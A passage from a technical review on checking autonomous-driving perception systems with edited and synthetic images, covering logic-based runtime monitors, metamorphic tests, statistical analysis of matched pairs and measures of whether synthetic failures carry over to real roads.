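The checks found errors that confidence scores would have hidden, including some in the traffic video that had higher scores than 94% of all boxes. But not every check suits every dataset. Kang and colleagues could not use the flicker check on nuScenes because it has only two labelled frames per second, and a car can pass through the view between frames.

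### Writing checks in a logic

Teams with many checks need a common way to write them. Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "for every object", and for the overlap of regions. An engineer can use it to require that every 3D box contain at least one laser point. Another rule requires a car's box to overlap its own earlier position by at least 10% for three frames, so a car that jumps across the image fails.

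Software can then test a whole recording against the formula. This may take impractically long for arbitrary formulas, but the researchers identified a large group that software can test efficiently. They also ran their rules on the human labels in public driving data and found inconsistencies, so a check failure can indicate a bad label as well as a bad detection.

These rules need a list of objects, and some conditions are hard to express that way. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, wrote rules about embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an image, and similar scenes usually have embeddings that are close together. The engineer supplies reference images of a condition, such as a robot gripper that is not holding anything. The condition holds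 at time *t* if

min over all references *g* of distance(*z*ₜ, *z*₉) ≤ ε

where *z*ₜ is the embedding of the current image, *z*₉ is that of a reference image and ε is a threshold. In one example, the threshold is 0.409 and the distances at four successive steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The rule "the gripper is always empty" fails at the fourth step, when the gripper has grasped an object.

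On recordings of real robot arms, this method reached an average F1 score of 0.813. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect. A vision-language model reached 0.390, but it was a small model from 2024, so the gap is a poor guide to how current models would do. Kapoor and colleagues did not test driving scenes, and they warn that the method works only if the network separates the relevant conditions well. In edited images, traces of editing could also move the embedding across the threshold when the condition has not changed.

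Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, trained networks to estimate physical quantities, such as the free distance ahead, and then calculated how far a rule was from failing. The calculation uses only minimums and maximums:

margin of "A and B" = min(margin of A, margin of B)

margin of "A or B" = max(margin of A, margin of B)

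margin of "always A" = the smallest margin of A in the period

Suppose a rule requires at least 10 metres of free road in each of the last three frames, and the estimates are 14, 12 and 9 metres. The margins are 4, 2 and −1, so the rule fails by one metre. Margins, like confidence scores, are useful for matched pairs because they show effects that don't change whether a check passes. For example, an edit might cut the smallest margin from 4 metres to 0.5 without causing a new check failure.

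The method also subtracts an allowance for estimation errors, based on separate calibration recordings. The true margin should then be at least as large as the reported one in 90% of cases. On data from Waymo vehicles, one version certified at 85.5% of time steps that the road ahead had stayed clear for the last 1.6 seconds. None of these certifications could have been false, because the rule held at every step. For a harder rule, which held 62% of the time, the monitor certified 32.6% of the steps, and 91.4% of those certifications were correct.

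The networks used simple overhead pictures rendered from the recordings, so these results do not show how the method would perform on camera images. The 90% guarantee assumes that new scenes come from the same source as the calibration scenes. Edited images break that assumption, so the engineer would have to recalibrate the method for them.

### Relations between source and edited output

Engineers often know how an edit should change the output, even without a label for the whole image. Adding a parked car must not remove an existing pedestrian, provided that the car doesn't hide the pedestrian. Rules like this are metamorphic relations. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* uses one that can be written in simplified form as:

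detections(edited image) − inserted object = detections(source image)

The program MetaOD pastes an object where it overlaps nothing else and ignores whether the detector finds it. MetaOD then treats the detections on the original image as true labels and calculates the average precision of the other detections on the edited image. Any result below 100% breaks the relation, though small shifts in a box are acceptable. In tests of eight detectors, 38,345 of 292,206 images (13.1%) broke the relation.

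That figure is hard to interpret because MetaOD did not adjust the pasted objects' lighting or add shadows, and the study has no control edit to show how many failures the pasting itself caused. In a smaller trial with a pasted bird, the relation failed on 17% of images when the bird was close to an existing object and on 10% when it was placed at random. The detectors may have trouble with crowded scenes, but the edges of a pasted patch may also interfere with detection more at close range.

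A relation that uses the source output as the truth can also fail when the detector's output improves. This happens if the detector mistakes a sign for a pedestrian in the source image but not in the edited one.

*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) also requires the system to find an inserted object and to stop reporting a deleted one. It tests vehicles that share their laser data. Its software filters out unrealistic scenes by keeping only scenes in which at least one vehicle's own detector finds the changed object. Although this discards some hard but valid scenes, the remaining failures are easier to interpret because the shared system has lost an object that one vehicle could detect alone.

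Relations can also concern driving behaviour. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to turn traffic rules into relations, for example that a vehicle approaching a junction should slow down if the editor adds a red light. Some relations depend on the vehicle's speed. Adding a 50 km/h sign shouldn't slow a car already driving at 40, and adding a green light should make a stationary car start moving but leave a moving car's speed unchanged. The software therefore tries to match each relation to footage of a vehicle travelling at a suitable speed.

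Only 41% of *AutoMT*'s tests on German footage and 48% of those on Californian footage passed its automatic validity checks. In most of the rejected tests, the requested change was not visible in the image. If a test was supposed to add a red light but none appeared, it is not an error for the car to keep its speed.

### Editing the image and the expected output together

Semantic image fuzzing changes a labelled image and updates the label where needed. The label then gives the expected output for the new image, so no one has to label it again. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, did this with street photographs in which every pixel has a label. To add a car, their software copied one from another photograph and labelled the new pixels "car". When it recoloured a car, it left the label unchanged.

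The researchers created 150,000 images and ran five segmentation models on them. They counted an inconsistency if the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point. They found 1,210 inconsistencies in 750,000 runs, or about 0.16%. Added cars caused 877 of them, added people 280 and recoloured cars only 53. Recolouring a car changes about as many pixels as adding one, so the number of changed pixels alone doesn't explain the failures. However, recolouring is a gentler edit because it leaves the car's outline and surroundings intact.

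Woodlief and colleagues then looked for unrealistic images among the failures. They inspected every image with a drop of at least five points and a tenth of those with smaller drops, and rejected any that at least one of the three researchers considered unrealistic. They rejected between 11% and 43% of the inspected images with drops of one to five points, depending on the model, and between 0% and 75% of those with larger drops. Typical defects were cars at the wrong scale, cars on top of people, mismatched lighting and missing shadows.

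These differences affect comparisons between models. EfficientPS had 477 inconsistencies and NVIDIA's model had 211. If the rejection rates for small drops (43% for EfficientPS and 11% for NVIDIA's model) applied to all inconsistencies, about 272 and 188 would remain, and the gap would shrink from 266 to 84. However, the 11% rate comes from only about 20 images.

### When the edit breaks the check

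A check can fail on an edited image even if the perception software has no fault. One cause is editing a video frame by frame. *ChordVideo* (2026) shows that this makes an object's appearance and structure fluctuate and the strength of the edit drift. Suppose an edit adds rain to three frames separately, and a pedestrian's detection score goes from 0.56 to 0.47 to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the pedestrian in the middle frame and the flicker check fails. The detector has responded to a real change in the images, but the edit may have changed details such as the pedestrian's coat from frame to frame, which real rain would not do.

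Software that edits the whole clip together reduces this problem. *AutoMT* edits one image and uses a video model to generate the rest of the sequence. In both cases, the engineer should make the no-change edit with the same video method.

Editing only the camera image can make a sensor check fail even when both detectors are correct. If the editor erases a parked car from the image, the LiDAR data still contain it. The camera detector then reports no car, the LiDAR detector reports one, and the pseudocode above counts a disagreement. Adding a pedestrian to the image causes the opposite disagreement, which only the second loop would find.

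According to *MultiTest* (2024), editing images and LiDAR data with separate methods does not guarantee that the results match. Its software instead inserts one 3D object and simulates what the camera and LiDAR would each record. An engineer who can edit only the image should leave out checks that compare it with LiDAR data.

An object drawn at the wrong scale can break a size rule. If the editor makes the pedestrian 170 pixels tall instead of 85 at a distance of 20 metres, the formula gives a height of 3.4 metres. The check fails because the test image is wrong, even if the detector's box and the distance are both right. The engineer should discard the image and look for others with the same error, including among images that passed every check.

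### An invented example with 1,000 pairs

An engineer runs one check on 1,000 source images, and on hazard-added versions and no-change edits of those images. The check fails on 50 of the source images.

| Result on source → edited image | Hazard edit | No-change edit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass → fail | 90 | 30 |
| Fail → pass | 20 | 20 |
| Fail → fail | 30 | 30 |
| Pass → pass | 860 | 920 |

After the hazard edit, failures rise from 50 to 120, a net increase of 7 percentage points. After the no-change edit, they rise from 50 to 60, or 1 point. If the no-change edit is a fair control, the hazard's content accounts for about 6 of the 7 points.

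McNemar's test shows whether a net increase is larger than chance would explain. It ignores pairs with the same result on both images. If an edit has no overall effect, the other pairs should be equally likely to change in either direction, like coin tosses. With *b* new failures and *c* new passes, the test statistic is:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

For the hazard edit, this is 70² ÷ 110 = 44.5, and for the no-change edit it is 10² ÷ 50 = 2.0. If there were no effect, values above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. The hazard result is far above that limit. The no-change result is below it, and a split at least as uneven as its 30 to 20 would occur by chance about 16% of the time. With fewer than about 25 changed pairs, the engineer should calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead of using this formula.

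Even with a value of 2.0, the editor may still be adding failures. The 95% range for its net effect runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the editor could account for a third of the increase after the hazard edit. The 30 new failures also matter more than you would expect from the small net increase. The no-change edit altered the result for 50 images, so many of the individual failures after the hazard edit may have nothing to do with the hazard.

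One significant result and one insignificant result don't show that the two edits differ. To test that, the engineer has to compare the hazard version of each scene directly with its no-change version. If 120 scenes fail with the hazard, 60 fail with the no-change edit, and 40 of these fail with both, then 80 fail only with the hazard and 20 fail only with the no-change edit. The statistic is 60² ÷ 100 = 36. With the same totals but no scenes failing under both edits, it would be 60² ÷ 180 = 20, which is still significant.

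The test assumes independent pairs, so resampling whole drives is safer when many pairs come from the same one.

Running more checks makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. With 40 independent checks and an edit that affects none of them, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each check is tested at 0.125% and the χ² threshold rises from 3.84 to about 10.4. The hazard result of 44.5 is well above that. A check with 20 new failures and 6 new passes has a χ² of 7.5, which would be significant if it were the only check but isn't when there are 40.

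This correction is stricter than necessary when checks tend to fail together, as flicker and class-stability checks often do. In a related problem, Hoxha and colleagues found that a monitor with a Bonferroni correction certified the clear road over 1.6 seconds in 46.4% of time steps, compared with 74.4% for a similar monitor without one. The monitors also differed in how they calculated their error allowance, so the correction may not explain the whole gap. Holm's method is a simple improvement for engineers with many checks. It compares the smallest probability with 5% ÷ 40, the next with 5% ÷ 39 and so on, and stops at the first probability that exceeds its threshold.

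### An order for working through the failures

The statistics show that the hazard edit had an effect, but the engineer still has to find out what happened in the 90 new failures. The table continues the invented example.

| Step | Set aside | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the image is valid | 18 | 72 |
| Repeat the edit with another seed | 14 | 58 |
| Look at the no-change edit | 16 | 42 |
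| See whether the check's assumptions hold | 12 | 30 |
| Compare the output with the true label | 6 | 24 |

The engineer should check first that the image is valid, because the later steps are pointless for a bad image and this check is quick. Woodlief and colleagues needed only a few seconds to recognise an unrealistic image. The engineer should also confirm that the added object is visible. Theodoridis and colleagues excluded 158 of their 51,276 samples because the inserted object was outside the front camera's view, where no detector could have found it.

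Next, the engineer repeats the edit with another random seed. If a failure does not recur, the engineer puts it on a separate list, since it may still reveal a weakness.

The engineer then sets aside failures that also occur on the no-change edit and runs the check on re-encoded copies of those images.

The fourth step is to check the rule itself. A rule that cars must not overlap may fail on a car transporter, and a sensor check assumes that both sensors recorded the same scene. For a metamorphic relation, the engineer should check whether the added object hides something and whether the vehicle was moving at a speed the relation covers.

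Finally, the engineer compares the output with the true label. In the example, the detector's output is correct on six edited images. For some of these, the detector may have been wrong on the source image. For the other 24, the output is wrong on a valid image, the failure is repeatable, and neither the editor's routine processing nor the check explains it. These are the best candidates for a perception fault, although a hazard drawn slightly wrong could still be the cause.

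To correct the overall result, reviewers have to judge all 1,000 pairs, or a random sample of them, without knowing which ones failed. If 18 of the 90 failing images are invalid, some of the 910 others probably are too, so removing only the invalid failures and rerunning McNemar's test would make the hazard's effect look too small.

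## Testing whether synthetic results hold for real images

A detector that repeatedly misses a pedestrian in valid edited images won't necessarily miss real pedestrians in similar scenes. Synthetic tests can produce failures that don't occur on the road and miss failures that do. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 reported measures from more than one area, such as perception and driving behaviour. The rest can't show whether, for example, better images also lead to more accurate conclusions about the vehicle.

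People who call a synthetic test set realistic may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Usual measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| The images look real. | FID, or ratings by people | Whether the system reacts to them as it would to real images |
| The system gives the same outputs. | Agreement between its outputs on a real and a synthetic image of the same scene | Whether it has the same reasons for them |
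| The system relies on the same parts of the image. | Difference between maps of the pixels that matter to it | Whether its outputs are right |
| Synthetic failures predict real ones. | Miss rates on matching real cases | Conditions for which nobody has real cases |

The second and third claims need real–synthetic pairs, in which a photograph and a synthetic image show the same scene. These differ from the matched pairs in a hazard test, where the edit changes the scene on purpose.

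### Images that look real

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A neural network trained on everyday photographs turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its content. Software then calculates the mean μ of these lists for each set of images, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together:

FID = ‖μ(real) − μ(syn)‖² + trace(Σ(real) + Σ(syn) − 2(Σ(real)Σ(syn))^½)

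The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the network produced only one number per image, FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. With means of 5 and 6 and standard deviations of 2 and 3, FID would be 1 + 1 = 2.

FID compares whole sets of images, so a few malformed cyclists among thousands hardly change it. It also tends to be too high for small sets, which makes test sets of different sizes hard to compare. FID uses a different network from the detector under test, so it may not register a texture that affects the detector.

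A single realism score also doesn't show what is wrong with an image. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) sorted failed weather and night edits by type of failure. Of 426 failed fog edits, 88.3% looked unrealistic but kept their content, and 10.1% had changed content. Of 834 failed snow edits, 27.9% had changed content. A team that adds snow should therefore spend more effort checking that the labels still match the images than a team that adds fog.

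Worse synthetic images can even give results closer to those on real photographs. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, trained ten generators to redraw KITTI photographs in the style of Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-rendered copy of some KITTI drives. The worst generator's images differed from the rendered images they were meant to reproduce by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the standard generator. Yet a model that marks the drivable road agreed better with its own output on the real photographs when given these images (an overlap of 0.58) than when given the standard generator's (0.38). A steering model showed the opposite pattern, so the result depends on the system under test.

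### Asking only for the realism that matters

If realism depends on the system, it makes sense to define it through the system. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, give four definitions for a single synthetic image *x*. Each requires that at least one real image *r* of the same described scene meets a condition, where *f* is the system and ε is a chosen limit:

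- Input fidelity: the distance between *x* and *r* is at most ε.
- Feature fidelity: the distance between the network's internal features for *x* and *r* is at most ε.
- Output fidelity: the distance between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*r*) is at most ε.
- Safety-aware fidelity: *f*(*x*) and *f*(*r*) are right or wrong about the same safety-relevant objects.

The researchers prove that input fidelity guarantees output fidelity only if the synthetic and real images differ by less than the network can tolerate without changing its output. Detectors often tolerate very little difference, as in the earlier example where invisible noise made a detector mistake a sign for a traffic light. Photorealism alone therefore doesn't guarantee output fidelity.

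Suppose a slow-moving vehicle approaches a nearby car, with another car 200 metres away. If the detector misses the distant car in the synthetic image but finds it in the real one, the outputs differ, but the synthetic image still has safety-aware fidelity because the distant car poses no danger. If the detector misses the nearby car in both images, the synthetic image also has safety-aware fidelity, because it reproduces a dangerous mistake that the detector makes on the real image. The synthetic image lacks safety-aware fidelity if the detector finds the nearby car in only one of the two images.

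Taken literally, the definition is lenient, because a synthetic image passes if just one of the endless possible photographs of the described scene leads to the same result. In their experiment, Cheng and colleagues used a stricter version, comparing each synthetic image with the photograph it came from.

They made synthetic versions of 90 KITTI photographs and ran three detectors on each pair of images. They counted inconsistent predictions, meaning objects that a detector found in only one image of a pair. Then they adjusted the synthetic images' contrast, brightness and sharpness, trying five values for each, to find the combination with the fewest inconsistencies. The table shows the results for photographs restyled to resemble the CARLA driving simulator.

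| Detector | Large objects, best setting | Large objects, worst setting | All objects, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 | 123 | 112 |
| SSD300 | 105 | 130 | 117 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 | 244 | 462 |

For Faster R-CNN, more than half of the inconsistencies involved small objects, which the researchers treated as too distant to matter. For the other two detectors, leaving out small objects made little difference. The best setting also varied between detectors, so a test set tuned for one may not suit another.

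Tuning helped only modestly, and even the best settings left more than one inconsistent large object per image. Cheng and colleagues used the same 90 pairs to choose the best of 125 combinations and to report the result, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new images. They leave testing on new images to future work and acknowledge that size is a crude substitute for a safety analysis. A small box can belong to a nearby child or to a pedestrian half hidden by a van.

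The comparison is harder when a generator works from text. The researchers had ChatGPT describe KITTI images and DALL·E 3 draw new ones from the descriptions, but they couldn't control how many vehicles appeared or where. This meant they couldn't match objects one to one, so they compared the overall miss rates for nearby objects instead.

### Does the system use the same evidence?

Decisive-feature fidelity (DFF) tests whether a model relies on the same features in a real image and its synthetic copy. A steering model might choose the same angle in both, but rely on lane markings in one and on the shape of the skyline in the other. The match would then be partly luck, and might not hold on another road.

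The method first finds out which pixels matter. It leaves the system unchanged and alters the image *x* in small steps to create a new image *x*′ that minimises

(*s*(*x*′) − target)² + *w* × mean|*x*′ − *x*| + λ × TV(*x*′)

Here *s* is a number that summarises the output, such as the steering value or the average probability that a pixel is drivable road. Its target is 0.1 away from its original value. The second term keeps the changes small. The third term, total variation (TV), penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. After 60 or 80 steps, the software picks the least altered version that achieved at least 80% of the intended change in output. The decisive map *M* records how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colour channels. Pixels that needed a large change count as decisive.

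The software does this for both images of a pair, averages each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and compares the grids:

DFF = (1 ÷ 256) × Σ (*M*(real) − *M*(syn))²

The sum runs over all 256 cells, and a lower value means the system used more similar evidence. Values can't be compared between systems.

A difference between two maps doesn't tell an engineer what to repair. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, therefore sort the evidence by type of object. A segmentation model assigns each cell to one of 19 classes, such as road, building or sky. For each class *k*, the software calculates *c*ₖ, the average of the decisive map over the cells of that class. The concept-level measure is then

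C-DFF = (1 ÷ 19) × Σ (*c*ₖ(real) − *c*ₖ(syn))²

Suppose the road averages 0.030 in the photograph and 0.020 in the synthetic image, the sky goes from 0.005 to 0.015, and nothing else changes. C-DFF is then (0.0001 + 0.0001) ÷ 19, or about 0.00001. The individual differences are more useful for repairs because they show that the system relies less on the road and more on the sky in the synthetic image.

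The researchers set limits on how high C-DFF could be, using the 90th and 95th percentiles of its values for real–synthetic pairs from three KITTI drives. They then checked what share of the pairs from two other drives stayed below each threshold. For a model that marks lane lines, the 90th-percentile threshold was 0.000044, so the pair in the example would pass even though the road's weight fell by a third.

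These thresholds are relative. By construction, 90% of the pairs used to set the lower threshold pass it, however poor the simulator is. A new pair that passes is therefore only shown to be no worse than the worst 10% of those pairs. The pass rate also depends heavily on the percentile chosen. In the *Mechanism Parity* study, one of the failed generators passed the steering check on 61.5% of pairs with a threshold at the 75th percentile and on 91.7% with one at the 95th.

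### When images and outputs agree but the evidence doesn't

*Mechanism Parity* compared 96 photographs with their versions from all ten generators, using three systems: a steering model and two models that mark drivable road and lane lines. This gave 2,880 comparisons. For each system, the study ranked the comparisons by how good the image looked and how well the outputs agreed, and separately by how much the decisive evidence differed. In 426 comparisons (14.8%), the image and outputs ranked well but the evidence ranked badly.

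If the two rankings were unrelated, 13.5% of the comparisons would fall into this group, whereas almost none would if good images and outputs guaranteed the same evidence. The observed 14.8% is close to the first figure, so checking images and outputs reveals practically nothing about whether the evidence matches. Because "well" and "badly" are relative to the other comparisons, the 14.8% is not the share of synthetic images that lead the system to the right answer for a wrong reason. In the paper's lane-line example, an output agreement of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as high because the average was only 0.12. "Good" images are those close to their rendered targets, which are not photographs.

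The maps could also be noisy, so the researchers checked whether the method can detect a real difference. They trained two copies of the steering model. The first learned to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image. The second saw similar patches with meaningless brightness and had to keep using the road. On 60 test images, the researchers set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model. The first copy's decisive map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the second. The first copy's DFF from the original model was also about twice as high as the second's. This is good evidence that DFF can detect when a model reaches a matching output for the wrong reason, at least for steering. The researchers could not build an equivalent test for the other two systems, and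 this one compares different models on the same image, not one model on a real and a synthetic image.

A second check was less reassuring. The researchers recalculated the differences using another common method for finding important pixels. The two methods ranked the pairs similarly for drivable road, with a correlation of 0.87, but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). The *C-DFF* study had trouble with steering too. In a sample of 50 images, the altered image typically ended 0.40 away from the target output, well outside the researchers' tolerance of 0.08. The drivable-road results are therefore the most trustworthy. They show a correlation of only −0.14 between output agreement and DFF, and noisy maps are unlikely to explain why it is so weak.

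Computing one DFF map takes about a second on a single graphics processor, so engineers can use DFF to screen for pairs to inspect by hand. Using it to train better generators is less promising so far. None of the generators trained this way preserved the decisive evidence significantly better than the standard one, although an earlier study by the same group found an improvement with a simpler adjustment method.

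Neither study tested a detector that draws boxes. An engineer could try using the confidence score of one pedestrian's box as the summary number *s*, but would first need to repeat the patch experiment to confirm that the maps are meaningful for that detector.

### Real and inpainted obstacles on the same roads

Even if a system used the same evidence in real and synthetic images, engineers would still want to know how often it fails on each. Mütze and colleagues ran Grounding DINO on 179 real street photographs from LostAndFound, a dataset of small obstacles on roads, which allows a direct comparison. They replaced the obstacle in each photograph with generated objects and discarded 41 failed edits by hand, leaving 3,539 inpainted images. Every labelled obstacle covered at least 3,000 pixels, so the results don't apply to very small or distant ones.

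The table shows the results at a score threshold of 0.1. All detectors received the prompt "object" except Faster R-CNN, which can find only the classes it was trained on.

| Detector | Real objects missed | Inpainted objects missed | False detections per real image | False detections per inpainted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 25 (14%) | 582 (16%) | 10.5 | 9.7 |
| OmDet | 27 (15%) | 879 (25%) | 2.1 | 2.3 |
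| MDETR | 38 (21%) | 1,334 (38%) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 142 (79%) | 1,356 (38%) | 3.8 | 11.4 |
| YOLO-World | 157 (88%) | 3,158 (89%) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grounding DINO's miss rates on real and inpainted objects are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Inpainted objects were clearly harder for OmDet and MDETR to detect. Faster R-CNN, however, missed inpainted objects only half as often as real ones, so a team that tested it only on inpainted images would be far too confident in it.

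One reason may be that Faster R-CNN produced three times as many false detections per image after inpainting, which tends to lower the miss rate. The generated objects may also resemble everyday things from its training data more than the real obstacles do. Counting only detections with the right class, or raising the threshold until both sets have the same number of false detections, would show how much of the improvement is real.

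Similar miss rates can also hide differences in how well the boxes fit. Grounding DINO's average recall, which is higher when boxes fit tightly, fell from 74% on real objects to 33% on inpainted ones. Mütze and colleagues suggest that the inpainted objects' lack of realism may be responsible. The drop may instead reflect the labelled boxes, which were drawn for the original objects and may fit the generated ones less well.

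To test what makes an object hard to detect, the researchers also inpainted 2,000 random objects at random places on the road in selected scenes. The detectors' misses clustered in certain areas of the image, even when the researchers inpainted only robots, so object type can't explain the clustering. They conclude that location matters more than object type, though the difficult areas differed between scenes, detectors and prompts. Their evidence is mainly maps of where the detectors missed objects, and they don't measure how much more location matters.

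This dependence on location seems to carry over to real objects to some extent. Across scenes, the number of misses in each of four inpainted datasets correlated with the misses on real objects at 0.44 to 0.61, while the inpainted datasets correlated with one another at about 0.90 to 0.96. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because each real scene has just one object, which the detector either finds or misses, while each inpainted scene has about 20. The correlation with real objects is still encouraging, but a much stronger test would be to place real objects in the areas where the detector missed inpainted ones, which the researchers had not yet done.

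Mütze and colleagues cite two earlier studies with more positive results. Loiseau and colleagues (2024) found that segmentation models' performance on unusual synthetic images correlated highly with their performance on unusual real ones, and Rosenzweig and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation for cars and pedestrians.

### Translating simulator images before testing

Another approach is to make simulator images more realistic before the system processes them. *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images* (Amini and Nejati, 2024) compares three image translators. CycleGAN trains two pairs of competing networks to convert images between two styles. Neural style transfer adjusts each image step by step until its textures match those of a chosen example. SAEVAE, the paper's own method, first trains a network to compress and rebuild images in the target style. It then trains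 a second network to redraw simulator images so that they keep their content and the first network can rebuild them well.

The researchers tested four steering networks on individual images and on 100 simulated drives.

| Test images | Steering error | Times out of lane per drive, range over four networks | Translation time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target style | 0.245 | | |
| Simulator, untranslated | 0.522 | 1.74 to 2.47 | |
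| SAEVAE | 0.364 | 1.31 to 1.59 | 0.05 s |
| CycleGAN | 0.469 | 1.36 to 2.15 | 0.30 s |
| Style transfer | 0.522 | 1.50 to 2.60 | 4.69 s |

SAEVAE closed 57% of the gap in steering error, CycleGAN closed 19%, and style transfer didn't help. SAEVAE added about 8% to the simulation time, while style transfer made the simulation take about ten times as long.

These results are weaker evidence about real roads than they look, because the target images for the steering networks came from the Udacity driving simulator, not a real camera. The study shows that a translator can make one simulator's images work better for networks trained on another's. It also used real KITTI photographs for a car detector, but that detector hardly worked. Its average precision was 1.4 out of 100 on the photographs, 0.7 on untranslated simulator images and 0.8 on simulator images translated by SAEVAE. We can learn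 little about a usable detector from differences between such low values.

Fewer failures also don't prove that a test has become more accurate. A translator that made every road easier to follow would reduce failures in the test, including ones the system also has in real traffic. To find out whether translation removes false alarms or hides real weaknesses, a team has to know what the system does on real roads. Better image scores can't replace that knowledge. According to Safaei and colleagues, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) found that quality measures for translated images don't consistently track how perception behaves.

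Translation can also be part of the search for failures. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) used a simulator only to produce label maps, which mark every pixel as road, car, building and so on. A network called Pix2PixHD turned each map into a realistic street image, and a search algorithm varied the simulated vehicle's position and direction to find diverse scenes in which a segmentation model did badly. The map also serves as the correct answer, as long as the translated image matches it. Some images don't, so the method filters them out. Retraining the model on the images it had failed on raised its accuracy by eight percentage points.

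Attaoui and colleagues trained the translator on the same dataset as the model under test, so the model is less likely to fail merely because the images look different from its training images. But the translator may also redraw a rare object as something more common in that dataset, making it easier to recognise than it would be on the road.

Preparing a translator is getting faster. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) lists 0.2 hours, apparently for training, for a diffusion-based translator in each of two set-ups, compared with 7.6 and 14.1 hours for CycleGAN. The study used the translator to help real vehicles drive with a model trained in simulation, so it doesn't show whether the translator makes failures in synthetic tests a more accurate guide to real ones.

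### How a team could run a transfer study

To test directly whether synthetic failures predict real ones, a team can make a prediction and check it on real images. Suppose the team has rendered pedestrians into street photographs, and the detector missed 24% of those half hidden behind parked cars and 8% of those in full view.

Before collecting any real images, the team writes down its prediction, for example that the real miss rates will differ by at least 8 percentage points. It also chooses the detector version, the score threshold, the required box overlap, the number of cases and the rules for excluding doubtful cases. Otherwise the team could easily adjust one of these afterwards until the results agree with the prediction.

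The team can take real cases from recorded drives or stage them on a closed track with dummies. People who haven't seen the detector's output should select the recorded cases from labels or laser data. The half-hidden and fully visible pedestrians should be similar in distance, lighting and clothing, and should come from many streets.

Suppose the team collects 300 real cases of each kind, and the detector misses 63 half-hidden pedestrians (21%) and 27 fully visible ones (9%). The difference is 12 points, with a 95% range of about 6 to 18 if the cases are independent. The weakness is clearly present in real images, but the difference might be smaller than the predicted 8 points. With only 50 cases of each kind and the same miss rates, the range would run from about −2 to 26, too wide to establish that the weakness exists in real images.

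Staged scenes allow a more detailed comparison. The team photographs an empty street, renders a pedestrian into the photograph, and then photographs a dummy in the same spot. Similar miss rates don't guarantee that the detector misses the same cases, as this invented result for the 300 half-hidden pedestrians shows:

| | Real one missed | Real one found |
|---|---|---|
| **Rendered one missed** | 36 | 36 |
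| **Rendered one found** | 27 | 201 |

The overall miss rates are close, at 24% for rendered pedestrians and 21% for real ones. A miss on the rendered pedestrian is a useful warning, because the detector then also misses the real one in 50% of cases, compared with 12% otherwise. But 27 of the 63 real misses occur in scenes where the detector found the rendered pedestrian. The team can therefore use the synthetic test to find out which conditions are difficult, but not to predict single failures. It also has to check real images of scenes where the synthetic test found no problem, or it would miss those 27 failures.

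If the team uses synthetic images to choose between detectors, it should also check whether they come out in the same order on real images. Kendall's tau measures this by looking at every possible pair of detectors:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that as many pairs of detectors are in opposite order as in the same order. In the LostAndFound results for the prompt "object", the five detectors have the same order by miss rate on real and inpainted objects, so τ is 1. With the prompt "object on the street", only six of the ten pairs have the same order, and τ falls to 0.2. YOLO-World drops from third place on real objects to last on inpainted ones, and OmDet rises from fourth to first, just ahead of Grounding DINO. A ranking that holds for one configuration may not hold for another, so the team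 should test the configuration it plans to use.

A weakness that carries over to real images may still have little effect on how the vehicle drives, for instance if the detector misses a pedestrian at first but finds them a moment later. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compared the effects of altered sensor data on individual models with their effects in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, where a physical vehicle reacts to partly or fully virtual surroundings. Results for single inputs predicted the vehicle's behaviour only moderately well for a camera model, and less well for a LiDAR model. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared four kinds of test, from pure software simulation to real driving, and found that mixed-reality tests, which combine physical driving with virtual elements, made perception more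 realistic without compromising safety or control. Such tests are a sensible intermediate step for hazards that are too dangerous to stage.

### What the rules ask of virtual tests

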